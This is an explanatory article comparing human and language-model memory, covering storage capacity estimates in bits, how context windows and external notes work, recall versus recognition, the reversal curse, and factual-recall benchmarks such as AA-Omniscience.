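# Human and Machine Memory, Skill Transfer and Knowledge Sharing Compared

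## What is being compared when human and machine abilities are set side by side?

Memory is the capacity to keep information and use it later. People hold that information in their brains, while a machine-learning system holds it in the numbers it acquired in training and in any text or files it receives while running. People and machines also reuse skills in new settings and pass on what they have learned, but by such different means that a claim like "AI has the better memory" is hard to check until someone specifies which kind of memory and whose. Most of the evidence on machines concerns large language models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and produce text one token (roughly three quarters of an English word) at a time.

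### Human memory

Psychologists sort human memory by what it holds and for how long. Working memory keeps a small amount of information active for seconds while a person uses it, such as when adding two prices in a shop. Episodic memory is memory of events in one's own life, including when and where they happened, such as who sat where at lunch last Tuesday. Semantic memory is general knowledge that a person can recall without remembering how they learned it, such as the meaning of a word or the capital of a country. Procedural memory covers skills and habits, such as riding a bicycle, that people build slowly through practice and that most cannot put into words.

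The types of memory depend on partly different brain areas. *Cognitive neuroscience perspective on memory* (Sridhar, Khamaj and Asthana, 2023) links working memory mainly to the prefrontal and parietal cortex, new memories of facts and events to the hippocampus (a structure deep in the temporal lobe), and motor skills to scattered areas including the cerebellum.

Lasting learning changes synapses, the junctions through which one nerve cell influences another. Activity can strengthen or weaken a synapse, and there is good evidence that such changes cause memory. *Neural ensembles* describes a 2014 experiment in which Roberto Malinow's group trained animals to fear a pulse of light on nerve fibres that normally carry sound, by pairing the pulse with a foot shock. Stimulation that weakened the synapses of those fibres switched the fear memory off, and stimulation that strengthened them switched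 it back on. Changes in synapses may not fully explain memory, since learning also changes how readily a nerve cell fires.

A new memory takes time to stabilize. In the standard account that Sridhar and colleagues give, the hippocampus and the cortex register an event at the same time. Over weeks, months or longer, the hippocampus guides the cortex until the cortex can hold the memory alone. Much of the detail about time and place is lost in the process, which is one way the memory of an episode becomes plain knowledge.

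### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the next. The weights (also called parameters) start out random, and training adjusts them.

Take the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". The network receives everything up to "is" and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose "Paris" gets 0.02. The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the token that actually came next, here −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. An algorithm, backpropagation, then computes the gradient: for every weight, how much and in which direction a small change would alter the loss. The training program moves each weight a little way in the direction that lowers it:

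new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The learning rate is a small number that keeps the steps short. If the model would now give "Paris" a probability of 0.05, the loss on this sentence has dropped to about 3.0, and the program goes on to other text. The same cycle works at any scale. *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes it for a model trained on nuclear-engineering text with a single graphics processor. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) puts the training text at trillions of tokens and the biggest models at over a trillion weights.

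This first phase, pretraining, produces a general predictor of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on smaller, more specific data, such as worked answers to questions. They also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to a score for the model's output. Every phase changes the same weights. Grammar, facts and skills end up spread across them, and no step stores the fact about Paris in a separate entry for France.

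Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* states that the way a neural network adjusts its connections during training directly mirrors the way nerve cells adjust theirs. The comparison is partly fair, because experience changes the strength of connections in both. But a synapse changes largely according to activity in the cells it joins, whereas backpropagation works backwards from an error at the network's output through every layer, so the similarity is too loose to show which system learns better.

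### Where a deployed model can hold information

Once a company has released a model for use, information can sit in three places.

A model's weights hold its parametric memory, the knowledge it can use without looking anything up. This knowledge covers an enormous range but stops at the date of the training data. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that training encodes probabilities in the weights rather than exact records, so a model that lacks a fact may still produce a fluent wrong answer.

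The **context window** is the text a model can take into account at one time, including the user's question, any documents the user pastes in and the answer so far. *Context windows*, a technical documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes it as a "working memory". Text in the window can change a model's behaviour a good deal, for instance when a user shows it three examples of a new format. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the bare model as a function, f(p) → a, that takes a prompt p and returns an answer a. Nothing carries over to the next call. A chatbot appears to follow a conversation because the software around it resends the earlier turns each time.

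**External notes** are files or databases that a model writes and later reads back into its context window. The model cannot do this without a harness, the software that supplies its tools, notes and record of past steps. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude requests to view, create or edit a file, the developer's application carries out the request, and the result comes back as text in the context window. The files persist between sessions, so Claude can pick up from them in any later conversation with access to the same store.

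An LLM agent with a bigger context window still needs notes. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a longer context enlarges working memory but does not provide storage that lasts across sessions.

Some research designs change weights during use. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) applies the update equation above while the model is in use, so the text it reads changes its weights. Google's Titans design keeps the main model fixed and updates a small attached memory module. In ordinary products, the weights don't change between releases, partly because training on new material can damage old abilities (catastrophic forgetting).

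Researchers often borrow the names of human memory types for these stores. The table gives the usual pairing.

| Human memory | Nearest machine counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Context window | The window can hold whole books, but nothing in it passes into the weights when the conversation ends |
| Episodic memory | External notes on past sessions | The model must reread its notes; a person recalls an event without looking it up |
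| Semantic memory | Weights | A person's knowledge changes daily; a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed |
| Procedural memory | Weights, and sometimes stored program code | A person improves by practising on the job; a deployed model's weights do not change with use |

Pairing human and machine abilities is a convenience. *Learning to Remember* (2026) treats cognitive science as a source of vocabulary for machine memory, not as a description of how machines store anything. The pairing for episodic memory is the weakest, because a machine's file of notes is more like a diary, which people also keep, than like remembering.

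### One phone number in four places

Suppose a colleague, Maria, has a new phone number and reads it out over lunch.

A person who hears a friend's new phone number at lunch can hold the digits in working memory for a few seconds, or longer by repeating them silently. If they do nothing more, they will probably forget the number before lunch is over. If they use it several times that week, synapses change and the memory begins to last. At first they may recall the lunch along with the digits. Months later they simply know the number, and may dial it faster than they could recite it. These changes happen without anyone directing them, but they are slow and unreliable, and the old number may keep coming to mind, so most people would save the new one in their phone.

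A language model's *weights* do not contain Maria's new number, because she changed it after training ended. If asked for the number without being given it first, the model should say it doesn't have it, but may produce plausible digits instead. To put the number into the weights, a developer would have to write training examples that contain it, fine-tune the model and release the result. A good reason not to do this is that everyone who used the new version would be using weights that had absorbed Maria's number.

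After a user types a number into the *context window*, the model can copy it into a message, reformat it or check it against a list. The number is absent from a new conversation. Transformer points out that telling the model "well done, remember that" doesn't change its weights.

With *external notes*, the harness saves a line such as "Maria's new number is…" to a file, and a later conversation can load it. Anthropic's help page *How does Claude's memory work?* describes how its consumer product does this, saving facts by topic as the user chats. Correcting a note is cleaner than correcting a human memory because one edit removes the old number for good. But a note has no effect until it is back in the context window, and harnesses limit how much they load. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's main notes file at the start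 of a session, so the model can't use a number stored on line 900 until that part of the file is loaded.

A person has a built-in ability to retain what they hear, but a deployed model normally lacks this and depends on its harness or on a developer's decision to retrain it.

### Copies

A trained model's weights are a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can load it on as many machines as they can afford. A copy is one running instance of a model with the same weights as other instances. One set of chips can serve many conversations at once, so the number of copies at work is closer to the number of separate context windows than to the number of computers.

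Two copies of a model begin with the same parametric memory. They differ in what their context windows hold and in the randomness that most products add when choosing each token. If a user gives Maria's number to one copy, the others can't use it unless they read the same notes file or receive new weights. But no two people have the same synapses, and nobody can load one person's violin skill into another. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton builds on this difference when he argues that copies can pool what each has learned.

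### One person, one copy, or everyone

Copying makes it easy to slide between three comparisons.

*One person with one copy* is the comparison for questions about ability, such as how much each can recall, how many examples each needs, and how steadily each works. Comparing *one person with a fleet*, meaning many copies at once, mostly measures quantity. A thousand copies can answer a thousand letters while a clerk answers one, even if each copy is a slightly worse clerk. *Humanity with a fleet* is the comparison for claims about what AI as a whole can do relative to people as a whole. The human side then includes specialists who disagree with one another, along with libraries and institutions, while the machine side may be many copies of a single set of weights.

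Transformer's article opens by suggesting that AI models may hold "more raw knowledge than 100,000 humans combined". This compares them only on the sort of knowledge that people write down, and for facts in print it may well be right. The 100,000 people also know their colleagues' phone numbers, their neighbours' faces and which stair in the house creaks, and hardly any of that is in a training set.

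A comparison also needs to specify whether the machine is a bare model or a model with a harness, because a result for the whole system is weak evidence of what the model can do alone. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Models failed to coordinate in the game until researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking, after which they played reasonably well.

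### A rule for fair comparison

The rule is short: same task, same aids, same scoring. Published comparisons break it often, and in both directions.

Giving humans and machines the *same task* means giving them the same preparation as well as the same questions. Van Duijn and colleagues note that human participants may get instructions and practice trials while the models they are compared with get neither. A low machine score then partly reflects the lack of preparation. Giving them the *same aids* means that if the model may consult its notes, so may the person. Denying notes to both is equally fair but answers a different question. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) proposes a test of this kind, in which the solver returns to a problem in a later session without its stored record of the earlier one. A person may still have learned something from the earlier session, but a model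 with fixed weights and an empty context window cannot have. The test is a sound way to check whether the solver itself has learned, but a poor guide to how well an office assistant with a working notes file will perform.

*Same scoring* rules out comparing a machine's best of ten attempts with a person's single attempt. It also requires care about which people represent "the human". *H-ARC* (2024), which tested people on a set of visual puzzles, describes its average as the typical result of a paid internet worker at a given rate of pay. Higher pay for correct answers or a stricter time limit might have changed that average.

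Even when conditions are matched, a score is only evidence of an ability. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system can do, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. A student can do well on a test by cheating, or do badly out of panic despite knowing the material. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses these cases to argue that researchers apply the distinction unevenly to language models, readily accepting that a model can succeed without competence but seldom that it can fail despite having it.

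Testing humans and machines under identical conditions can also be unfair. *Just aware enough* (2026) discusses the psychologist Chaz Firestone's 2020 argument that a "species-fair" comparison must allow for the particular constraints on a machine's performance. For example, a model that has the answer but cannot produce it in the required format has failed at formatting. These allowances should cover only how questions are presented and answers are given. Extra knowledge, extra attempts or private notes are advantages in the task itself, and anyone who gives them to only one side should report this next to the score.

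## How much information can a brain and a language model store?

Researchers usually compare how much a person and a model know in bits, a unit that works for both. One bit is enough to identify which of two equally likely possibilities is true, and identifying one of n equally likely possibilities takes log₂ n bits. The day of the week someone was born contains about 2.8 bits of information. Maria's new phone number contains about 33 bits if all ten digits are unpredictable, because there are ten billion possible numbers. Eight bits make a byte.

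On this measure, stored knowledge is whatever lets a person or a model do better than guessing. The number of bits does not depend on how useful the knowledge is. Whether a mushroom is poisonous is at most one bit of information, far less than a phone number contains.

One estimate of the human brain's storage is about a billion bits, and another is about eight quadrillion. They differ by a factor of millions, mainly because the researchers counted different things.

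### What people retain

The low figure comes from *How Much Do People Remember?* by the psychologist Thomas Landauer (1986), who based his estimate on memory tests rather than anatomy. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1988) describes the method in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*. Landauer reviewed experiments, his own and other people's, in which volunteers read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later, they took true/false or multiple-choice tests, which detect even vague memories. Many of the experiments also tested a group that had never seen the material. If that group picks the right picture half the time and the volunteers pick it nine times in ten, only the difference counts as memory. Landauer converted these differences into bits and divided by study time.

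Landauer estimated that people learn close to two bits a second, whatever the material. Seventy years of sixteen-hour days contain about 1.5 billion seconds, so a person who learned at that rate and forgot nothing would store about 3 billion bits. Landauer also made estimates that allowed for forgetting, and others based on how much information people need for the things they do from memory. These all came to around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, about the size of a few dozen phone photographs.

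Merkle thinks the figure is probably right only to within a factor of ten. It could be too high, because few people study as hard all day as volunteers do in an experiment. It could also be too low, because tests measure only what the experimenter thought to ask about, and Landauer did not measure motor skills such as riding a bicycle.

### What synapses could hold

The high figure is based on the size of synapses. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used electron-microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus about six micrometres across. Most synapses there are on spines, tiny knobs on the receiving branch of a nerve cell, and synapses on spines with bigger heads tend to be stronger. If the brain stores information as synaptic strength, the amount each synapse can store depends on how many sizes the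 brain can reliably tell apart.

To find out, Bartol and colleagues looked for places where one nerve fibre made two synapses on the same branch of another cell. Both synapses in such a pair have had the same history of activity, so any difference in size shows how imprecisely the brain sets it. In 17 pairs the spine heads were nearly identical, with a typical variation of 8.3% of their average volume. Across all the pairs, volumes ranged over a factor of 60. Bartol and colleagues then divided that range into steps, each wide enough for an ideal observer to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time:

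number of sizes = log 60 ÷ log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

A synapse can hold about 4.7 bits, which is log₂ of the 26 sizes it can take. This estimate comes from a handful of synapse pairs in one region of the rat brain, though a stricter 76% threshold gives a similar result of 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

The estimate for a whole human brain comes from publicity about the paper by Bartol and colleagues, not from the paper itself. Futurism's *The Memory Capacity of Human Brain Could be 10 Times More* quotes Terry Sejnowski, one of the senior researchers, putting the brain's capacity at "at least a petabyte", or a quadrillion bytes. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* gives the same number and a count of 100 trillion synapses.

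These numbers are inconsistent. A hundred trillion synapses at 4.7 bits each would store 470 trillion bits, or 59 trillion bytes, about a seventeenth of a petabyte. Synapse counts vary a good deal, but even the roughly 600 trillion given in the Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain* would store only about 350 trillion bytes. The petabyte is a loose upper figure, and 59 trillion bytes is easier to defend.

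Either way, the calculation counts the states that synapses can be in. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* treats such counts as upper bounds, which only an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could reach. A brain has to retrieve its information through the firing of nerve cells, and Bartol and colleagues note that one incoming signal is too noisy to reveal a synapse's strength. Paul Reber, a memory researcher at Northwestern University, told Scientific American that capacity doesn't limit people, because they store things more slowly than they experience them.

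### What fits in a model's weights

Researchers can measure a model's capacity more directly, because they control everything it reads. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. A program drew each person's details at random from 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two pronouns. These details contain about 48 bits per person. The biographies also gave the city where each person worked, but the employer determined the city, so it added no information. In a set of a million people, each name adds about 7 bits, since the model has to learn which million of 160 million possible names are in use. The whole set contains about 55 million bits.

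Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the fewest bits a model must have stored to reach its measured accuracy, then divided by its number of parameters. They found about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of model sizes and shapes. They estimated that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They counted facts that a model can give in answer to a question, such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?", rather than passages it can recite word for word.

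Models stored 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven parts of junk text for every part of useful text, capacity for the useful facts fell a further twentyfold at 100 exposures, but only 1.3-fold at 1,000. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia article, reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold. Much of a commercial model's training text is junk, and many facts appear in it only rarely, so 2 bits per parameter is what weights can hold under good conditions.

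In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure raw storage with no contribution from reasoning. A model that answers "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" correctly may have memorized the answer or calculated it, so they trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token held 11 bits and each string held 704 bits.

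A model that has memorized a string assigns high probability to each of its tokens, and a compression program can use those probabilities to encode the string in fewer bits:

bits memorized = bits in the original strings − bits needed to encode them with the model's help

Morris and colleagues kept enlarging the dataset until this number levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the added precision was not used to store data.

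The random strings may give a higher figure than the biographies partly because a model does not have to learn any English to memorize them. The figure also varies with the type of model and the training. Song and Ye (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, 2026) adapted the same method to another family of small models and got only 0.785 bits per parameter. The largest model in the random-string experiment had 20 million parameters, so applying the result to a trillion-parameter model means extrapolating 50,000-fold.

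### Which figures are comparable?

With that caution, the table sets a model with a trillion parameters beside one person.

| Estimate | What it counts | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer, one adult | What people know when tested | about 1 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 2 bits per parameter | Facts a well-trained model can give in answers | 2 trillion |
| Morris and colleagues, 3.6 bits per parameter | Random text a model can memorize | 3.6 trillion |
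| A trillion weights of 16 bits each | Size of the model's file | 16 trillion |
| 100 trillion synapses at 4.7 bits | States the synapses can take | 470 trillion |
| The petabyte in the press | The same, with a looser total | 8,000 trillion |

The model's 2 to 3.6 trillion bits are 2,000 to 3,600 times Landauer's figure for a person. The petabyte estimate is about 2,000 to 4,000 times larger than the model's figure, and the 470 trillion bits that the synapse count supports are 130 to 235 times larger. Whether the model stores more or less than a person therefore depends on the human estimate used. These estimates are compatible because Landauer's is for retained knowledge, while the two larger ones are physical ceilings.

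The fairest comparison of knowledge is between Landauer's billion bits and the 2 trillion bits from the biographies, because both figures come from testing what the learner can produce and allowing for what anyone could have guessed. The comparison is still imperfect, because Landauer estimated what an ordinary adult has learned, while 2 trillion bits is what a model could hold after ideal training.

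The right hardware comparison is between the synaptic figure and the size of the model's file, since both multiply the number of connections by the number of bits each can represent. By that measure, the brain's capacity is about 30 times larger, or 500 times if the petabyte estimate is right.

Models also use a far larger share of their storage capacity than people do. A model can fill between an eighth and a quarter of the capacity of its 16-bit weights with stored information. A person's billion bits are about 1/470,000 of what the synapses could represent. People must use some of the rest for seeing, walking and following speech, which Landauer's tests did not cover. Landauer speculated that people retrieve facts so flexibly and creatively because they have much more hardware than they need for storage.

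### Rare facts and model size

Capacity experiments use artificial data, so they don't show how much real models know. To investigate this, Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models, including commercial ones, on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The questions ask for facts that nobody could work out, such as the year a particular museum was founded. Knowing that it was founded in the past five centuries still leaves about 500 possible years, so identifying the right one takes about 9 more bits of information, which reasoning can't supply.

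Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six models of increasing size, starting at half a billion parameters. Each question went into the tier of the smallest model that could answer it, and questions that none of the six could answer went into the seventh. Li dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, and later removed 89 more, most of them because they were ambiguous.

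Li then compared scores with size for 93 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download and whose parameter counts are therefore public. They ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The scores followed the logarithm of size closely:

score = 0.159 × log₁₀(number of parameters) + a constant

Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). Many of the larger models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Their total number of weights predicted knowledge better than the number used for each token, as one would expect if facts are spread across all the weights.

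A score that rises with the logarithm of model size is consistent with a fixed number of bits per parameter. A model ten times larger may hold ten times as many facts, but the additional facts are rarer, and the tenfold increase raises the score by roughly one tier out of seven. Some of the pattern comes from how Li built the test, which kept questions that larger models on the ladder could answer and smaller ones could not. This selection can't explain the whole pattern, because scores on SimpleQA, a separate quiz of short factual questions, track size almost as well (an R² of 0.90, though for only ten models).

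Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models did not store significantly more facts than older models of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test that depends heavily on reasoning, models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month. Developers have made models of a given size much better at reasoning, but on this evidence they have not found a way to store more facts in the same number of weights.

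Li also used the formula in reverse to estimate how many parameters an open model would need to match a commercial model's score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 83%, equivalent to an open model with about 5.3 trillion parameters, though the margin of error is wide, from 1.7 to 17 trillion. Low scores are harder to interpret. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62%, lower than earlier versions, mainly because it declined to answer more often, according to Li. Its score is therefore a better measure of recall than of storage.

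A model is also more likely to store a fact that people write down often. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but most of them leave out the year it opened. Models are much better at naming prominent places and institutions than at giving their dates. No computer scientist whose work had fewer than 50 citations was familiar to more than 15% of the models.

### Does a model know thousands of times more than a person?

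Geoffrey Hinton's claim that language models hold more knowledge than a person in fewer connections has grown stronger since 2023. In May of that year, according to Fortune (2023), he said that GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one human, although it had at most a trillion connections and the brain has 100 trillion. That October, he concluded on the television programme *60 Minutes* that a chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections", in an exchange that Digital Scholarship reprints. In November 2025, he told an audience at Georgetown University that models know thousands of times more than a person does, using about 1% as many connections, according to the Spanish newspaper La Razón's report *Geoffrey Hinton, padrino de la IA, asusta sobre el poder*.

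The claim about connections is reasonable for a model with a trillion parameters. But if the brain has 600 trillion synapses, the model would have closer to a sixth of 1% as many connections as the brain.

"Thousands of times more" matches the comparison with Landauer only in the best case for the model, where training stored at least 2 bits per parameter. At the 1 bit that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for rarer facts, the ratio falls to 1,000, and the twentyfold loss they found from junk text lowers it further to 50. Landauer's figure could also be off by a factor of ten, which would raise or lower any of these ratios. Hinton's earlier claim of "hundreds" was safer. A large model almost certainly holds far more written facts than any one person, but neither claim covers everything a person knows, because the human figure leaves out motor skills.

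Hinton's inference about learning is weaker. A model stores far more facts per connection, about 2 bits per parameter against 0.00001 bits per synapse if Landauer's billion bits are spread over 100 trillion synapses. But a large model is trained on trillions of tokens and may need hundreds of exposures to a fact to store it that densely, while a person can learn a colleague's number in a week. Hinton's own remarks at Georgetown suggest this explanation. La Razón quotes him as saying that people have very little experience and an enormous number of connections, while models have the reverse.

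A 70-year life lasts about 2.2 billion seconds, so a person has about 45,000 synapses for each second. With that many synapses, a brain has little need to store facts densely. No one lives long enough to read as much text as a language model is trained on, so no one knows how densely a brain could store facts from that much text.

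## How reliably can each recall what it has stored?

A person can know an actor's name and still be unable to say it. The name is somewhere in memory, since it seems obvious as soon as a friend says it. Psychologists test recall and recognition separately. In free recall, people produce what they remember without help. In recognition, they pick out what they have met before from things they haven't. People and language models both do much better at recognition, so testing one with multiple choice and the other with free recall is a poor way to compare them.

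### How well people remember pictures

In *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, Standing (1973) tested both recall and recognition on the same material. Each group of ten students saw or heard 200 items once, at five-second intervals. They then had 40 minutes to write down as many as they could, with a short description for each picture. Finally, they took 40 recognition trials, each with one old item and one new one. The table gives the average number remembered out of 200, corrected for guessing.

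| Material | Recognized | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 175 | 52 |
| Spoken words | 143 | 38 |
| Printed words | 135 | 25 |
| Printed nonsense syllables | 49 | 11 |

The students recognized three to six times as many items as they could recall.

The experiment that gave the paper its title used recognition only. Five students looked at 10,000 photographs, 2,000 a day for five days, and then chose the familiar picture in 160 pairs. They made 27.2 errors on average, so they were right 83% of the time. To correct for guessing between two pictures, Standing assumed one lucky guess for every error:

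pictures remembered = 10,000 × (160 − 2 × 27.2) ÷ 160 = 6,600

People vary a good deal in how much they retain. Standing also tested a gifted mathematician who reported almost no mental imagery. He retained about 250 of 1,000 pictures, while the other students averaged 770.

Standing's photographs were so varied that a rough idea of each one ("a wedding") might have been enough to recognize it. Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008), in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, therefore made the wrong answers harder to reject. Fourteen volunteers spent five and a half hours looking at 2,500 objects for three seconds each, then picked the object they had seen from each of a series of pairs. They were right 92.5% of the time when the other object was of a different kind, 87.6% when it was another example of the same kind, and 87.2% when it was the same object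 in a different state or pose. They could not have prepared for these pairs, because they did not know which objects would be tested or what would appear beside them.

These scores show that people retain far more visual detail than they can describe, but as Brady and colleagues warn, this is not photographic memory. Choosing between two pictures is one of the easiest memory tests. *Keeping it real*, a review of visual cognition, notes that other tests have given lower estimates of how many pictures people retain, but have found no loss of detail in the pictures they do retain.

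### Forgetting and false memory

In the 1880s, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own forgetting by learning lists of nonsense syllables, waiting, and recording how much less work it took to relearn them. He saved 58% of the original effort after 20 minutes, 34% after a day and 21% after a month. This pattern of steep early loss followed by a long, slow decline is called the forgetting curve. Brady and colleagues found a similar curve over a couple of hours. Their volunteers also watched for repeated pictures, and still caught about 80% of repeats after seeing 1,023 other pictures in between.

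A deployed model has no forgetting curve because its weights are fixed. Its answers may vary from one attempt to the next, but it is as likely to produce a given fact in June as it was in January.

When people recall something, they partly rebuild it from general knowledge and from whatever they have heard since. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident. They asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked another 50 the same question with "hit" instead. A week later they asked both groups whether there had been any broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the students who had read "smashed" remembered some, compared with 7 of those who had read "hit".

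False memories can also arise without a misleading question. Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott (1995) read people lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream". In their first experiment, people recalled the obvious missing word, here "sleep", for about 40% of the lists. The associations that help a person remember the real words also produce the false one.

### Facts a model has stored but cannot produce

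A language model that gets a fact wrong may never have learned it, or may have stored it in its weights but failed to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish the two cases without looking inside the model.

The study used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as Oasis playing their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, and had it either finish the sentence or answer a question. It passed if more than half of its gradable answers, from eight attempts, were right. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they removed the article and asked four questions. Two followed the article's direction (where did Oasis first play?) and two reversed it (which band first played at the Boardwalk?). A model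 counted as knowing the fact only if it passed all four.

The leading models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. When they had to answer at once, they failed to recall 26–34% of them. When they could "think", meaning write out intermediate text before answering, the failures fell to 11–12%. Smaller models more often lacked the fact itself. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts missing from the weights fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures grew.

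Some of the gap between storing and recalling comes from the definitions. A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes either of two tests that show it a hundred or so words of the original article. It counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four of the other tests. A person held to the same standard would also seem unable to recall much of what they had stored. But the definitions can't explain why the gap is wider for some facts than for others. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-visited fifth. It could directly recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-visited pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least-visited.

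Thinking helped most with the obscure facts, even though recalling where Oasis first played requires no reasoning. Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking works as a search. In models built for thinking, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not directly recall, and at most 20% of those it had not stored. They liken this to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people often find a lost word by going over related ones or by retracing where they learned it. The behaviour is similar, but no one has shown that the two searches work in the same way.

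These results also qualify the last section's evidence on capacity. Tests that count correct answers measure what a model can retrieve, so they may understate what its weights hold. But Wikipedia covers fairly prominent facts, and a model may well not have stored the really obscure ones.

### The reversal curse

A language model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails when given B and asked for A. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse. They trained models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could answer when asked what Hawthorne had composed, but not when asked who had composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The effect was milder for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

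Next-token prediction causes this. Each training pass over the Hawthorne sentence makes the model more likely to produce "Abyssal Melodies" after "Uriah Hawthorne", but does little for the reverse order, because the model never had to predict in that direction.

Newer models still show the gap, though it is smaller. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the forward direction and 74% in reverse, and that thinking reduced the difference from nine points to two. Their test was easier than the one with invented facts, because a true fact may well appear in the training text in both orders.

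The models also answered the same questions with four answers to choose from. In this format, reverse questions were no harder than forward ones, and they were easier for nine of the 13 models. So the models have some link from the Boardwalk back to Oasis and can use it when they see the name, but they can't reliably produce the name themselves.

The curse largely disappears when the sentence is in the context window. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2025) wrote documents containing invented facts, which could not have been in the model's training data. They then either fine-tuned a Gemini model on the documents or put them in its context window. The model was much better at reversing facts and combining two facts into a conclusion when the documents were in context. Fine-tuning did produce some reversals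 when the facts belonged to a larger, connected body of knowledge.

When the statement and the question are both in its context window, a model can match "Abyssal Melodies" in one to "Abyssal Melodies" in the other and read off the name beside it. The weights hold only a changed tendency to continue certain text in certain ways, so the model has no sentence to reread. To work around this, Lampinen and colleagues had the model write out reversals and other inferences while the documents were in context, then added that text to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model became more flexible.

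A person who hears about Hawthorne over dinner can answer in either direction afterwards, but the fairer comparison is with a model that has the sentence in context, because the person heard it recently and can go back to it. People also have trouble reversing long-practised sequences. Most know the alphabet perfectly but would struggle to recite it backwards.

### Right, wrong and "I don't know"

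For anyone who relies on a source of facts, a wrong answer is usually worse than none. Two current tests of what models can recall without documents or web search therefore count wrong answers separately from refusals. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 short questions from the older SimpleQA. When the test was released, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, ahead of GPT-5.

The other test has more recent results. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 questions to models on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They aimed for questions that only an expert in the field could answer. They also told each model to answer only if confident, and that declining was better than being wrong. The main score is

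net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

A second figure, the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right. A model that knows little can still have a low rate if it declines to answer instead of guessing.

In November 2025 the most accurate models, Grok 4 and GPT-5, got 39% of the questions right. Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. The best net score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. By September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), the testing company that runs the benchmark, had measured 67.2% accuracy for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra later reached a net score of 44 on the original questions, the best in Artificial Analysis's rankings.

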